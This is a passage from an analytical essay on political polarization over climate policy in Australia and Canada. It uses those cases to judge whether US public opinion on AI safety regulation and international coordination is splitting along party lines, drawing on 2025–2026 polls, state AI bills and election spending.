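Canada's Conservatives won the argument over the consumer carbon charge. When Trudeau resigned, both leading candidates to succeed him, Mark Carney and Chrystia Freeland, promised to drop it. Carney won and ended the charge from April 1, 2025, which took away the issue the Conservatives had planned to campaign on. He then defeated Poilievre in the general election that month.

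The industrial carbon price survived in a weaker form. In May 2026, Carney signed an agreement with Alberta, the main oil-producing province, that would bring the province's effective carbon price to 130 dollars per tonne by 2040 (The Canadian Press, *Alberta energy deal does little to reduce Canada's emissions*, 2026). The Canadian Press also reported a Canadian Climate Institute study suggesting that the deal would do little to reduce emissions. Carney retreated partly because Alberta was heading for a vote on separation. Cortright's *Mark Carney Abandons Trudeau's 'Divisive' Climate Policies* quotes him as saying that the earlier policies would have helped people "who wish to pull Canada apart."

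The effect of Canada's consumer charge on emissions is much harder to estimate than the effect of Australia's carbon price on power station emissions. The charge started low and rose every year, several provinces had their own schemes, and the pandemic disrupted travel and fuel use a year after the charge began.

### How far apart were the voters?

*Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) provides the best long comparison. It uses surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020 to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers is explained by their party. A score of 0 means that party doesn't predict how dangerous someone thinks climate change is, and a score of 1 means that it predicts their answer exactly. The score rose in both Australia and Canada. The increases were steepest in the United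 States, Australia and New Zealand, where party came to predict views on climate change better than views on economic policy.

This measure can't be converted into a gap in percentage points, but Kousser and Tranter report one for Australia from several years after the split. In late 2015 and early 2016, 90 percent of Labor supporters and 49 percent of Coalition supporters backed emissions trading, a gap of 41 points. Both parties had promised the policy in 2007.

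Polls allow a clearer before-and-after comparison in Canada. In *The Conservatives' great big climate problem*, Maclean's quoted Frank Graves of the polling firm EKOS, who put the gap between Conservatives and Liberals on climate change at 12 points in 2015 and 36 points by 2020. By 2015, the parties had been fighting over the Kyoto treaty for more than a decade, and four years had passed since a Conservative government announced that it was leaving. Yet on this measure, most of the division among voters came after 2015.

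Canseco's *Canadians and Americans drifting further apart on climate change* reports that by November 2024, 73 percent of people who had voted Liberal but only 42 percent of Conservatives called climate change a "major crisis". That 31-point gap was close to the 36-point gap between Harris and Trump voters on the same question. The carbon tax divided Canadians more than climate change itself did. The Angus Reid Institute's *Centre-left support for carbon tax still strong* (2025) reports that in January 2025, 80 percent of likely Conservative voters wanted to abolish the tax, compared with 19 percent of those who would vote for a Carney-led Liberal Party. Yet Huddart and Silva's *Climate policy isn't partisan* (2026) finds that more Canadians on the right support climate policy than oppose it. A party's voters can be open to acting on a problem and still want to abolish a particular measure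 that their leaders have spent three years attacking.

### Domestic policies fell more often than treaties

Repealing a carbon price and leaving a treaty are different acts, and a government can do either one alone.

| Decision | Domestic policy | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2011 | No national carbon price to repeal | Left Kyoto |
| Australia, 2014 | Repealed the carbon price | Stayed in Kyoto, then ratified Paris in 2016 |
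| Canada, 2025 | Ended the consumer charge, kept the industrial price | Stayed in Paris |
| Australian Coalition's plans, 2026 | Would repeal the 2022 targets and the safeguard mechanism | Says it still supports Paris |

In total, governments carried out two major reversals of domestic policy and one treaty exit. The difference is larger if we count lesser measures, such as Australia's cut to its renewable electricity target. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that a change of government threatens domestic policy first.

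Staying in a treaty is weak evidence that a country is carrying it out. Canada remained a member of Kyoto for almost seven years under a government that openly refused to implement it. Paris is also easy to stay in, because each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. An agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems would probably be more like Kyoto, with specific limits that a government either keeps or breaks. A new government that scrapped the domestic rules would have to leave the agreement or violate it.

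Australia's parties are now fighting over a kind of trade clause that was routine five years ago. A proposed trade agreement with the European Union would commit Australia to carrying out its Paris obligations, making its climate promises harder to break. According to Hannam (2026), in *Canavan "cannot have it both ways" on net zero and free trade*, the Nationals' leader, Matt Canavan, called the deal "a sneaky backdoor" to net zero. The Coalition's foreign affairs spokesperson, Ted O'Brien, objected that it would constrain future Australian governments, which is the purpose of such a clause. The Lowy Institute's *Coalition's climate backsliding sells the young short* points out that a Coalition government signed a trade agreement with Britain in 2021 that also contained climate commitments, and that at least one Liberal senator sees nothing new in the European version.

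### Did voters or party leaders move first?

Participants in the Australian split disagree about who started it. Andrew Southcott, a Liberal legislator, told Kousser and Tranter that politicians were reacting to a "groundswell" among rural voters worried about the economy. Penny Wong, Labor's climate minister at the time, blamed hard-liners in the Liberal Party. Each account suits the person giving it, but Abbott's victory over Turnbull was so narrow that it is difficult to believe voters left the Coalition no choice. If one legislator had switched sides, Turnbull would have remained leader and the party would have kept supporting emissions trading, with the same electorate.

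Kousser and Tranter also ran two experiments to test whether leaders could influence voters. They mailed a national survey in two versions, which differed in whether the questions mentioned party leaders' positions, and 1,211 people returned it. One question asked about emissions trading, which both Turnbull and the Labor leader, Bill Shorten, supported. Learning this raised support among Coalition voters from 49 to 58 percent but lowered it among Labor voters from 90 to 80 percent, perhaps because a scheme that Turnbull liked now looked less ambitious. The gap between them shrank from 41 points to 22, with slightly more than half of the change due to the drop in Labor voters' support.

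The other question was whether Australia should keep its renewable electricity target, which Shorten wanted to keep and Abbott wanted to reduce. Support for keeping it fell from 70 to 54 percent among Coalition voters when they were told where the leaders stood, and barely changed among Labor voters. People with no party answered both questions much the same way whether or not they were told the leaders' positions. Only about a quarter of those eligible replied. The experiments also took place six years after the split, so they cannot show who moved first in 2009. They show that leaders could move their voters in either direction, even after years of public argument. This is mostly encouraging for a cross-party campaign on AI, but an endorsement from the other side may put off some people who already agree.

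In Canada it is harder to separate the leaders' influence from voters' own reasons for changing their views. Korzinski (2023), the Angus Reid Institute's research director, reported that support for the carbon tax had fallen by 11 points since 2021, as Poilievre's slogan gained ground and inflation squeezed household budgets at the same time. Worry about climate change also fell among supporters of every major party between 2021 and 2025, and fell more among Liberals than among Conservatives. Conservative cues are unlikely to explain that decline, and the rising cost of living is a more plausible cause.

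The Liberals' own reversal is clearer. Carney and Freeland promised to end the consumer charge when fewer than one in five of their likely voters wanted it abolished, so they were plainly not following their existing supporters. They were probably thinking of the voters they needed to win back.

In Australia, party leaders seem to have caused the public's division over climate policy more than they responded to it, and in Canada the parties had split over Kyoto well before most of their voters divided. Still, I would not call either country a pure case of elites leading the public. Party leaders also ran the popular campaigns that did most to end carbon pricing, telling people that climate policy was raising their bills. A rule that applies to a few AI companies might be less vulnerable to such a campaign than a charge at the gas pump, and Canada's industrial carbon price did outlast its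 consumer charge. But Australia's carbon price also applied to companies, and Abbott could still campaign against it as a tax on everyone because it raised household electricity prices by an estimated 10 percent.

### What carries over to the United States

Neither country requires anything like the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. Canadian governments rarely ask Parliament to approve an international agreement, as Policy Options noted after the Kyoto vote. The cabinet can also withdraw from one on its own authority, as a federal court ruled in the Kyoto case (JURIST, *Canada court finds decision to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol legal*, 2012). In Australia a parliamentary committee examines a treaty and makes a recommendation, but the government ratifies it. These cases therefore do not show what would happen to an AI treaty that had already won over many senators from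 the other party. They are a better guide to executive agreements.

Australia and Canada offer some evidence on whether parties protect policies they have approved. Australia's Coalition ratified the Paris Agreement and still says it supports it, while planning to repeal the targets that Labor passed. But the Coalition has abandoned its own net zero goal and wants to scrap its own safeguard mechanism, and Canada's Liberals ended their own carbon charge. Approval by both parties may help a policy last, but it does not guarantee much once the policy becomes unpopular or a new leader needs something to campaign against.

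American laws are harder to repeal than Australian or Canadian ones. A party with a majority in Canada's House of Commons can usually change the law as it likes, whereas repeal in the United States requires the approval of both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. An AI safety law passed by Congress would therefore probably last longer than Australia's carbon price did, but the same requirements make such a law harder to pass. They don't apply to executive orders, which a president can revoke without Congress.

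Australia and Canada make reversal after a party split look more common than it is, because they are well known for the collapse of their climate policies and both export large amounts of fossil fuel. Caldwell and colleagues found that which party people supported also increasingly predicted their concern about climate change in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Switzerland, yet all five countries have kept carbon taxes for well over a decade. Much of the division in those countries is between supporters of green parties and right-wing populist parties, while the larger parties that usually lead governments are closer together. Unfortunately for American campaigners, the United States is more like Australia and Canada, where the division is between the parties that take turns in power.

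## Have Americans divided by party over AI risk?

In 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted stricter rules for AI. Support was higher among Democrats, usually by 10 to 25 percentage points, whereas the parties are more than 50 points apart on climate change. The gap on AI grows when a poll question mentions the president or the government's record, and nearly disappears when it asks only whether safety matters. But most Democrats polled want to coordinate with other countries on AI, while most Republicans want to act alone, which is bad news for anyone hoping for an international agreement.

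### Concern about AI

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Fifty percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned, and about one in ten in each party were more excited (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*).

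This tie is recent. In 2023, Pew found that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Over the next two years, concern fell by nine points among Republicans, to 50 percent, and rose by five among Democrats, to 51 percent. The parties may stay tied, or these trends may continue and make Democrats the more concerned party.

Two polls from September 2026 fit the second possibility better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports on a poll for The Economist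 from a few days earlier, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Neither question repeats the Pew Research Center's, so the gaps of 22 and 24 points don't prove that the parties have moved apart since 2025. A person can dislike AI in daily life and still be comfortable with the speed of its development. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, said that AI might make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that "the speed doesn't really bother me." Pew repeated its own question in June 2026 and found 52 percent of all adults more concerned than excited, about the same as a year earlier. The parties could still have moved in opposite directions while the total stayed steady.

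About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the issue that matters most to many campaigners. Labow reports similar shares in both parties. The parties also agreed about protecting workers. They disagreed more about other goals, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm.

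Many people who worry about AI are thinking mainly of people misusing it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Jobs are a more partisan worry. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that half of employed Democrats but only 32 percent of employed Republicans feared losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, based on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026.

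### Safety rules

The AI Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that advocates AI safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It asked whether the government should create a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans were in favor. About a week before the poll, President Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit models for a voluntary security review. A Republican could therefore support a review without feeling at odds with the president.

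Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters a broader question in a six-day poll that ended on October 5, 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports that 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, and that a third of Republicans thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

The parties were further apart on limiting the construction of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. In the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported limits. A campaign for national limits would therefore start with a more divided public than a campaign for safety reviews, though data centers may look like an ideal subject for a mass campaign because their noise and their use of power and water annoy many people nearby.

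Most Democrats and most Republicans say the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said so. In a September 2026 CNN poll, the figures were 85 and 63 percent, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight*. These gaps of 24 and 22 points are less than half the 56-point gap on whether the government is doing too little about climate change, the closest comparison between the two issues. A Republican senator who votes for an AI safety law would be siding with most Republican voters, which is rarely true of a vote for a climate law.

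### AI companies

Every year the Harris Poll scores the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America. In 2024, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 it was 12 points higher, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems*. The gap between the parties also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of voters, but the same pollster measured the same thing twice, which is rare in polling on AI.

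One likely reason is Trump's embrace of the industry after he returned to office. Another is that young people, who have more cause to worry about entry-level jobs, lean Democratic. In the Harris survey, 40 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages.

Anthropic's case does not fit well with the idea that Republicans simply follow the president. Early in 2026, the company angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet a few months later, Republicans and Democrats rated its reputation only 1 point apart. Perhaps few voters noticed the quarrel. Even in October, 83 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026).

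### Working with other countries

From May 15 to 18, 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent chose coordination and 49 percent chose independence. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, which implies a gap of about 20 points in support for coordination.

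The same voters had hardly differed by party on safeguards. When Fox asked whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose protecting the public. The sample probably contained about 400 people from each party, so chance alone could explain that 6-point gap, but it is much less likely to explain the gap on coordination.

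The 20-point gap on coordination is no larger than the gap on whether AI is developing too fast. But most people in both parties think AI is developing too fast, while the two parties' majorities disagree on coordination. A president who signs an AI agreement could therefore please most of one party's voters and displease most of the other's, even if both groups want strict rules at home.

Part of this division is probably older than the argument over AI. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 adults whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States, while about a third of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union. Most people in both parties distrusted China, though Republicans were slightly more likely to. Someone who already dislikes European regulation has a reason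 to prefer that the United States act alone, whatever they think about advanced AI.

Climate change is a less reassuring comparison for international agreements than it was for domestic rules. A small majority of Republicans told Pew they supported American participation in international climate efforts, while only about 40 percent of Republicans in the Fox poll chose coordination on AI. The wording could easily explain the gap, because Pew asked about taking part, whereas Fox made people choose between coordination and independent action. Some voters who chose independence might still accept a treaty that also bound China. But the Fox result gives little reason to assume that Republicans who worry about AI will support an agreement.

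### The gaps side by side

The table puts the main results in order of the size of the gap, with two climate questions at the bottom for scale.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
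| Review advanced models before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Stricter AI regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | Fox News, May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
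| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Limit data center construction | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 points |
| OpenAI's reputation | Axios Harris, 2026 | lower score | higher score | 12 points on the score |
| *Climate:* effects of warming have begun | Gallup, March 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |
| *Climate:* government is doing too little | Pew, March 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |

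The rows use different samples and wording, so differences of a few points between them mean little. Party gaps on climate change were similar between 2001 and 2006, before they widened.

### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls in September 2026 disagreed about which party handles AI better, which suggests that voters had not come to see AI safety as one party's issue. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports on a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more, a difference within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans were ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters.

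Democrats also lead on AI in other polls from that autumn, by varying amounts. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) puts them ahead 42 percent to 29. That 13-point lead nearly matches their 12-point lead in the same poll on which party should control the House, so it may reflect the mood before the midterm elections more than anything Democrats had said about AI. Navigator Research found a 9-point Democratic lead in early October. In the AP-NORC survey the lead was only 2 points, with 23 percent trusting the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans.

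The most consistent result is that many people trust neither party on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent said so. In Navigator's, 44 percent trusted neither party or weren't sure, compared with 20 percent on immigration and 26 percent on jobs and the economy. In July 2026, Pew asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on AI policy, and 51 percent said neither (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

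Neither party has issue ownership of AI. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. Democrats may therefore find it easier to claim the issue if the debate over AI becomes mainly about young people's jobs.

### How wording, sponsors and low knowledge affect the results

Question wording has the largest visible effect on the gap between the parties. *Trump and AI* asked 1,007 likely voters several kinds of question on September 15 and 16, 2026. When asked to choose between safety and innovation, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety, a gap of 7 points. The gap grew to 36 points when the question was about Trump's handling of AI policy, which 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of.

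The Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The gap is a poor measure of disagreement about AI, because people who know nothing about AI policy can still say which politician they prefer.

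The same problem affects questions that don't name anyone. When a pollster asks in 2026 whether "the government" has done too little about AI, that means Trump's government, so some Democrats will say yes because they think poorly of Trump, and some Republicans will say no out of loyalty. The gaps of 22 and 24 points on this question may overstate how much the parties disagree about regulation. Asking people to choose between safety and innovation probably understates the disagreement, because few people want to say that safety comes second, and choosing safety doesn't commit them to anything specific.

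Question wording also explains much of the confusion about which party voters trust on AI. Far fewer people choose a party when a pollster offers "neither" as an answer. Together, the parties received 82 percent in the New York Times/Siena poll but only 44 percent in AP-NORC's. Navigator asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", which probably lowered the Republicans' share because only a third of Americans approved of Trump's handling of AI at the time.

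Sponsors matter because they choose what to ask and what to publish. The AI Policy Institute wants safety rules and benefits from showing that both parties support them, and its question produced the smallest gap between the parties of any on a specific policy. *Trump and AI* names no sponsor. But CNN, Reuters and Annenberg have no obvious stake in the result, and they also found Republican majorities for more regulation, so a sponsor's interest can't explain the majorities. It may explain why one poll has a gap of 12 points and another 19, although samples of this size could differ by that much through chance.

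Sponsorship explains even less about issue ownership. Rasmussen, whose polls usually lean toward Republicans, and Navigator, a progressive polling project, both reported a Democratic advantage.

Americans are reasonably familiar with AI but know much less about its politics. In the Annenberg survey, 78 percent had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 67 percent had used it in the past month. Navigator Research found that 65 percent were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and that 59 percent had heard little or nothing about Trump's AI summit and the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". In *Trump and AI*, only 2 percent had no opinion of Trump's performance as president, but 29 percent of respondents and 42 percent of Republicans had no opinion of his AI policy.

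People who know little about a subject can change their answers quickly. Between September and October 2026, the share of Republicans with a favorable view of AI rose from 47 to 54 percent in Navigator's polls, and the unfavorable share fell from 48 to 39 percent. The shift came shortly after the summit, where Trump argued that companies should regulate themselves, which suggests that Republicans were following his cue. But they had been just as favorable in December 2025, so September, when extinction warnings filled the news, may have been the exception.

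Low knowledge makes the current agreement harder to interpret. Republicans and Democrats may both want safety rules for their own reasons and continue to want them, or many may not have learned what their party thinks. *Trump and AI* gives some reason to fear the second possibility. Most Republicans put safety first, but 42 percent of them believed that Trump put innovation first, and only 28 percent believed he put safety first. Many Republicans therefore put safety first without knowing Trump's view or while believing he disagrees, yet only 18 percent disapproved of his AI policy. If the subject became more prominent, some would probably think less of Trump's policy and others would change their minds about AI, as some Australian Coalition voters did about renewable electricity once they learned Abbott's position.

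### What has sorted so far

Democrats tend to favor more regulation of business in general, so a gap of 12 or 19 points on AI rules might always have existed, without the parties having moved apart. Pollsters have asked only a few of these questions more than once, and the trends differ from question to question.

Concern about AI in daily life did not divide by party in June 2025, although Republicans had previously been more concerned. The later polls on speed and serious risks suggest that Democrats may since have become more worried than Republicans. Attitudes to OpenAI and several other technology companies have clearly begun to divide by party, and so has confidence in the government to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports, from a February 2026 survey, that Democrats now have less confidence in government regulation of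 AI than Republicans do. This reversal followed a change of president, and the parties might switch again after the next one.

Majorities in both parties support domestic safety rules, though there is a moderate gap between the parties, with no established trend. The belief that government should keep AI under human control is about equally common in both. The second step in the worry about a mass campaign is that voters will sort themselves by party, and so far they have not done so on these two questions.

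Unlike a federal safety law, international coordination already divided Democratic and Republican majorities in May 2026, before the summer's largest surge of public attention to AI risk. With only one poll, it is impossible to tell whether that division is new. Campaigners for a federal law can start from agreement and try to protect it, while those seeking an international agreement would have to persuade Republican voters who share their worry about AI but mostly prefer that the United States deal with it alone.

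## What is pulling AI toward one party or the other?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want stricter rules for AI, but politicians, companies and donors could still give them reasons to disagree. AI bills in state legislatures have divided the parties when they reopened an older dispute, such as the one over racial discrimination. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, more than a hundred Democratic campaigns ran ads attacking technology companies. In those elections, the Democrats backed by the main AI safety network supporting candidates in both parties won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost, but Republicans did very badly that year regardless of their views on AI.

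### Four triggers in state legislatures

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines state AI policy between 2019 and 2022, when few legislators had a party line to follow. It uses a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states and traces AI laws through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. It describes four triggers that can make a new issue partisan: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tool, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field people link the issue to.

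A 2019 Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. The bill originally required proof that software used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial was free of bias. Supporters warned of racial bias, opponents replied that there was none, and the bill narrowly cleared committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement and argued instead that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the new version unanimously.

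In Illinois, partisan disagreement came from the choice of policy tool. A 2019 law that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a follow-up bill required employers that let AI alone decide whom to interview in person to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans voted against it as a burden on small businesses, even though it had no means of enforcement. The survey fits this pattern, since 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to something lighter.

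Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing or asked for major exemptions from it, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In the survey, Republicans put much more weight on listening to private companies than Democrats did, but both parties were about equally willing to consult academics on specific questions, such as AI's ethical risks.

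A year later, some Colorado Republicans voted for a stricter measure, which stopped police and public schools from buying more facial recognition systems for a time. Crime and policing usually divide the parties, but this bill was also about schools. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", or choosing the policy field where a new issue will meet the least partisan resistance. But the testimony, rather than the choice of field, may have won the Republicans over. Six academics testified for the bill, and only two witnesses testified against it.

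The triggers are therefore hard to separate. The second Illinois bill introduced both a heavier policy tool and the subject of race, and the two Colorado bills differed in almost everything. The survey is weak evidence too. Only about 2 percent of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. On police use of AI, 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, a gap too large to blame on chance. But where the survey shows no difference between the parties, it could easily have missed a 15-point gap.

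None of these bills was about catastrophic risk. Still, Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement is easier when AI seems to create a new problem than when it seems to worsen an old one. That is encouraging for people worried about losing control of AI, because neither party has a traditional position on it. The remedies look more likely to divide the parties, because binding limits are the kind of formal regulation that Republican legislators liked less. Democratic legislators were also much more interested than Republicans in hearing from bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union, which fits the division among voters over international coordination. A campaign that also takes up racial bias, jobs and the environment may gain marchers but raise several issues that divide the parties.

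Business interests can also pull Republicans toward regulation. The Idaho bill's best-organized supporter was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail. The new software threatened that business. Other industries threatened by AI could also back regulation, but Jacobson and colleagues expect this to become less likely as AI developers get better at lobbying. They also suspect that some early agreement between the parties was shallow. Republicans may accept a mild notification rule to keep out stronger rules, while Democrats may accept it as a first step toward those stronger rules.

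### Attention brought local officials closer together

Public attention alone does not seem to make AI partisan. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Republican and Democratic local officials moved closer together on regulating AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16.

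This is some of the best evidence that AI can become much more prominent without becoming more partisan. The obvious limit is that people were reacting to a product, before any president had taken the industry's side or any election campaign had used AI to attack opponents. The officials, like the state legislators, also disagreed by party more about what to do than about what AI would bring.

### Beliefs about jobs

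Jobs are a likely source of future division. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein and others of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked how AI would affect prices, products and employment, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They sorted people into four types by their pattern of answers. People who saw AI as a threat tended to want policies to delay or stop job losses, including bans on some automated systems. Optimists preferred education and retraining.

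These beliefs lined up with existing political loyalties, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. A single survey can't show whether people took their beliefs from their party or would have held them anyway. One way to find out is to give people the same message from different sources. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with a representative sample of Americans, which randomly varied the content and source of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. A similar experiment on loss of control, with party labels attached, would be useful.

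Political scientists disagree about how voters sort into parties. On one account, politicians take positions first and voters follow. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, argues that voters' own choices contribute at least as much. As the parties' positions become clearer, people with settled views on technology and regulation move to the party that shares them. If that is right, keeping Democratic politicians off the stage at a rally would prevent less sorting than campaigners hope. But Saunders also notes that voters rank AI well below inflation, immigration and healthcare, so few seem likely to change parties over it soon.

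For now, each party's leaders are divided over AI. Saunders puts Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders among the Democrats hostile to AI, and Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon among the Republicans. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, and JD Vance, the Republican vice president, are friendly to it. According to the news outlet NOTUS, attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them.

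"Friendly" and "hostile" are crude labels, though. Saunders counts Alex Bores as friendly to AI. Bores is a New York Democrat who wrote one of the first state AI safety laws, and in 2026 the industry's main election group spent millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress.

### What candidates said about AI in 2026

Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, but only two Democratic ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The increase is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the first is a number of races and the second a number of ads, and the 2026 count covers a wider range of messages. Tech Oversight Project also has a stake in the result, since it wants Democrats to claim the issue.

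Most of these ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, but that was not the main theme. Democrats were therefore trying to become the party of public anger at the industry more than the party of concern about catastrophic risk, though voters may soon stop distinguishing between the two.

The industry's side also supplied partisan cues. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes a Kansas ad by Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that backs Republicans. The ad promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit." The group spent only $81,000 on the race, but conservatives who remember the ad have learned that left-wing Democrats want AI regulation.

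The worry about a mass campaign starts with the idea that public concern leads the parties to send voters opposing signals, which partly happened in 2026. Democrats made use of voters' anger about data centers and Trump's closeness to the companies building them. AI safety protests were tiny by comparison and are an unlikely cause, but a bigger safety movement would give a party another source of public concern to use.

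### Three groups of spenders

Much of the money in American elections comes from super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies three groups that spent heavily on AI in 2026.

**Leading the Future** is the industry's main network. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. The network wants a single federal law to replace state AI laws and has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

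**Public First** was set up to counter it and supports binding rules for the leading AI companies. It comes closest to a cross-party campaign, because it also has an arm for each party and wants both to take up the issue. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. But *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million in one quarter to the super PAC that supported Bores. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money reached campaigns. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million personally.

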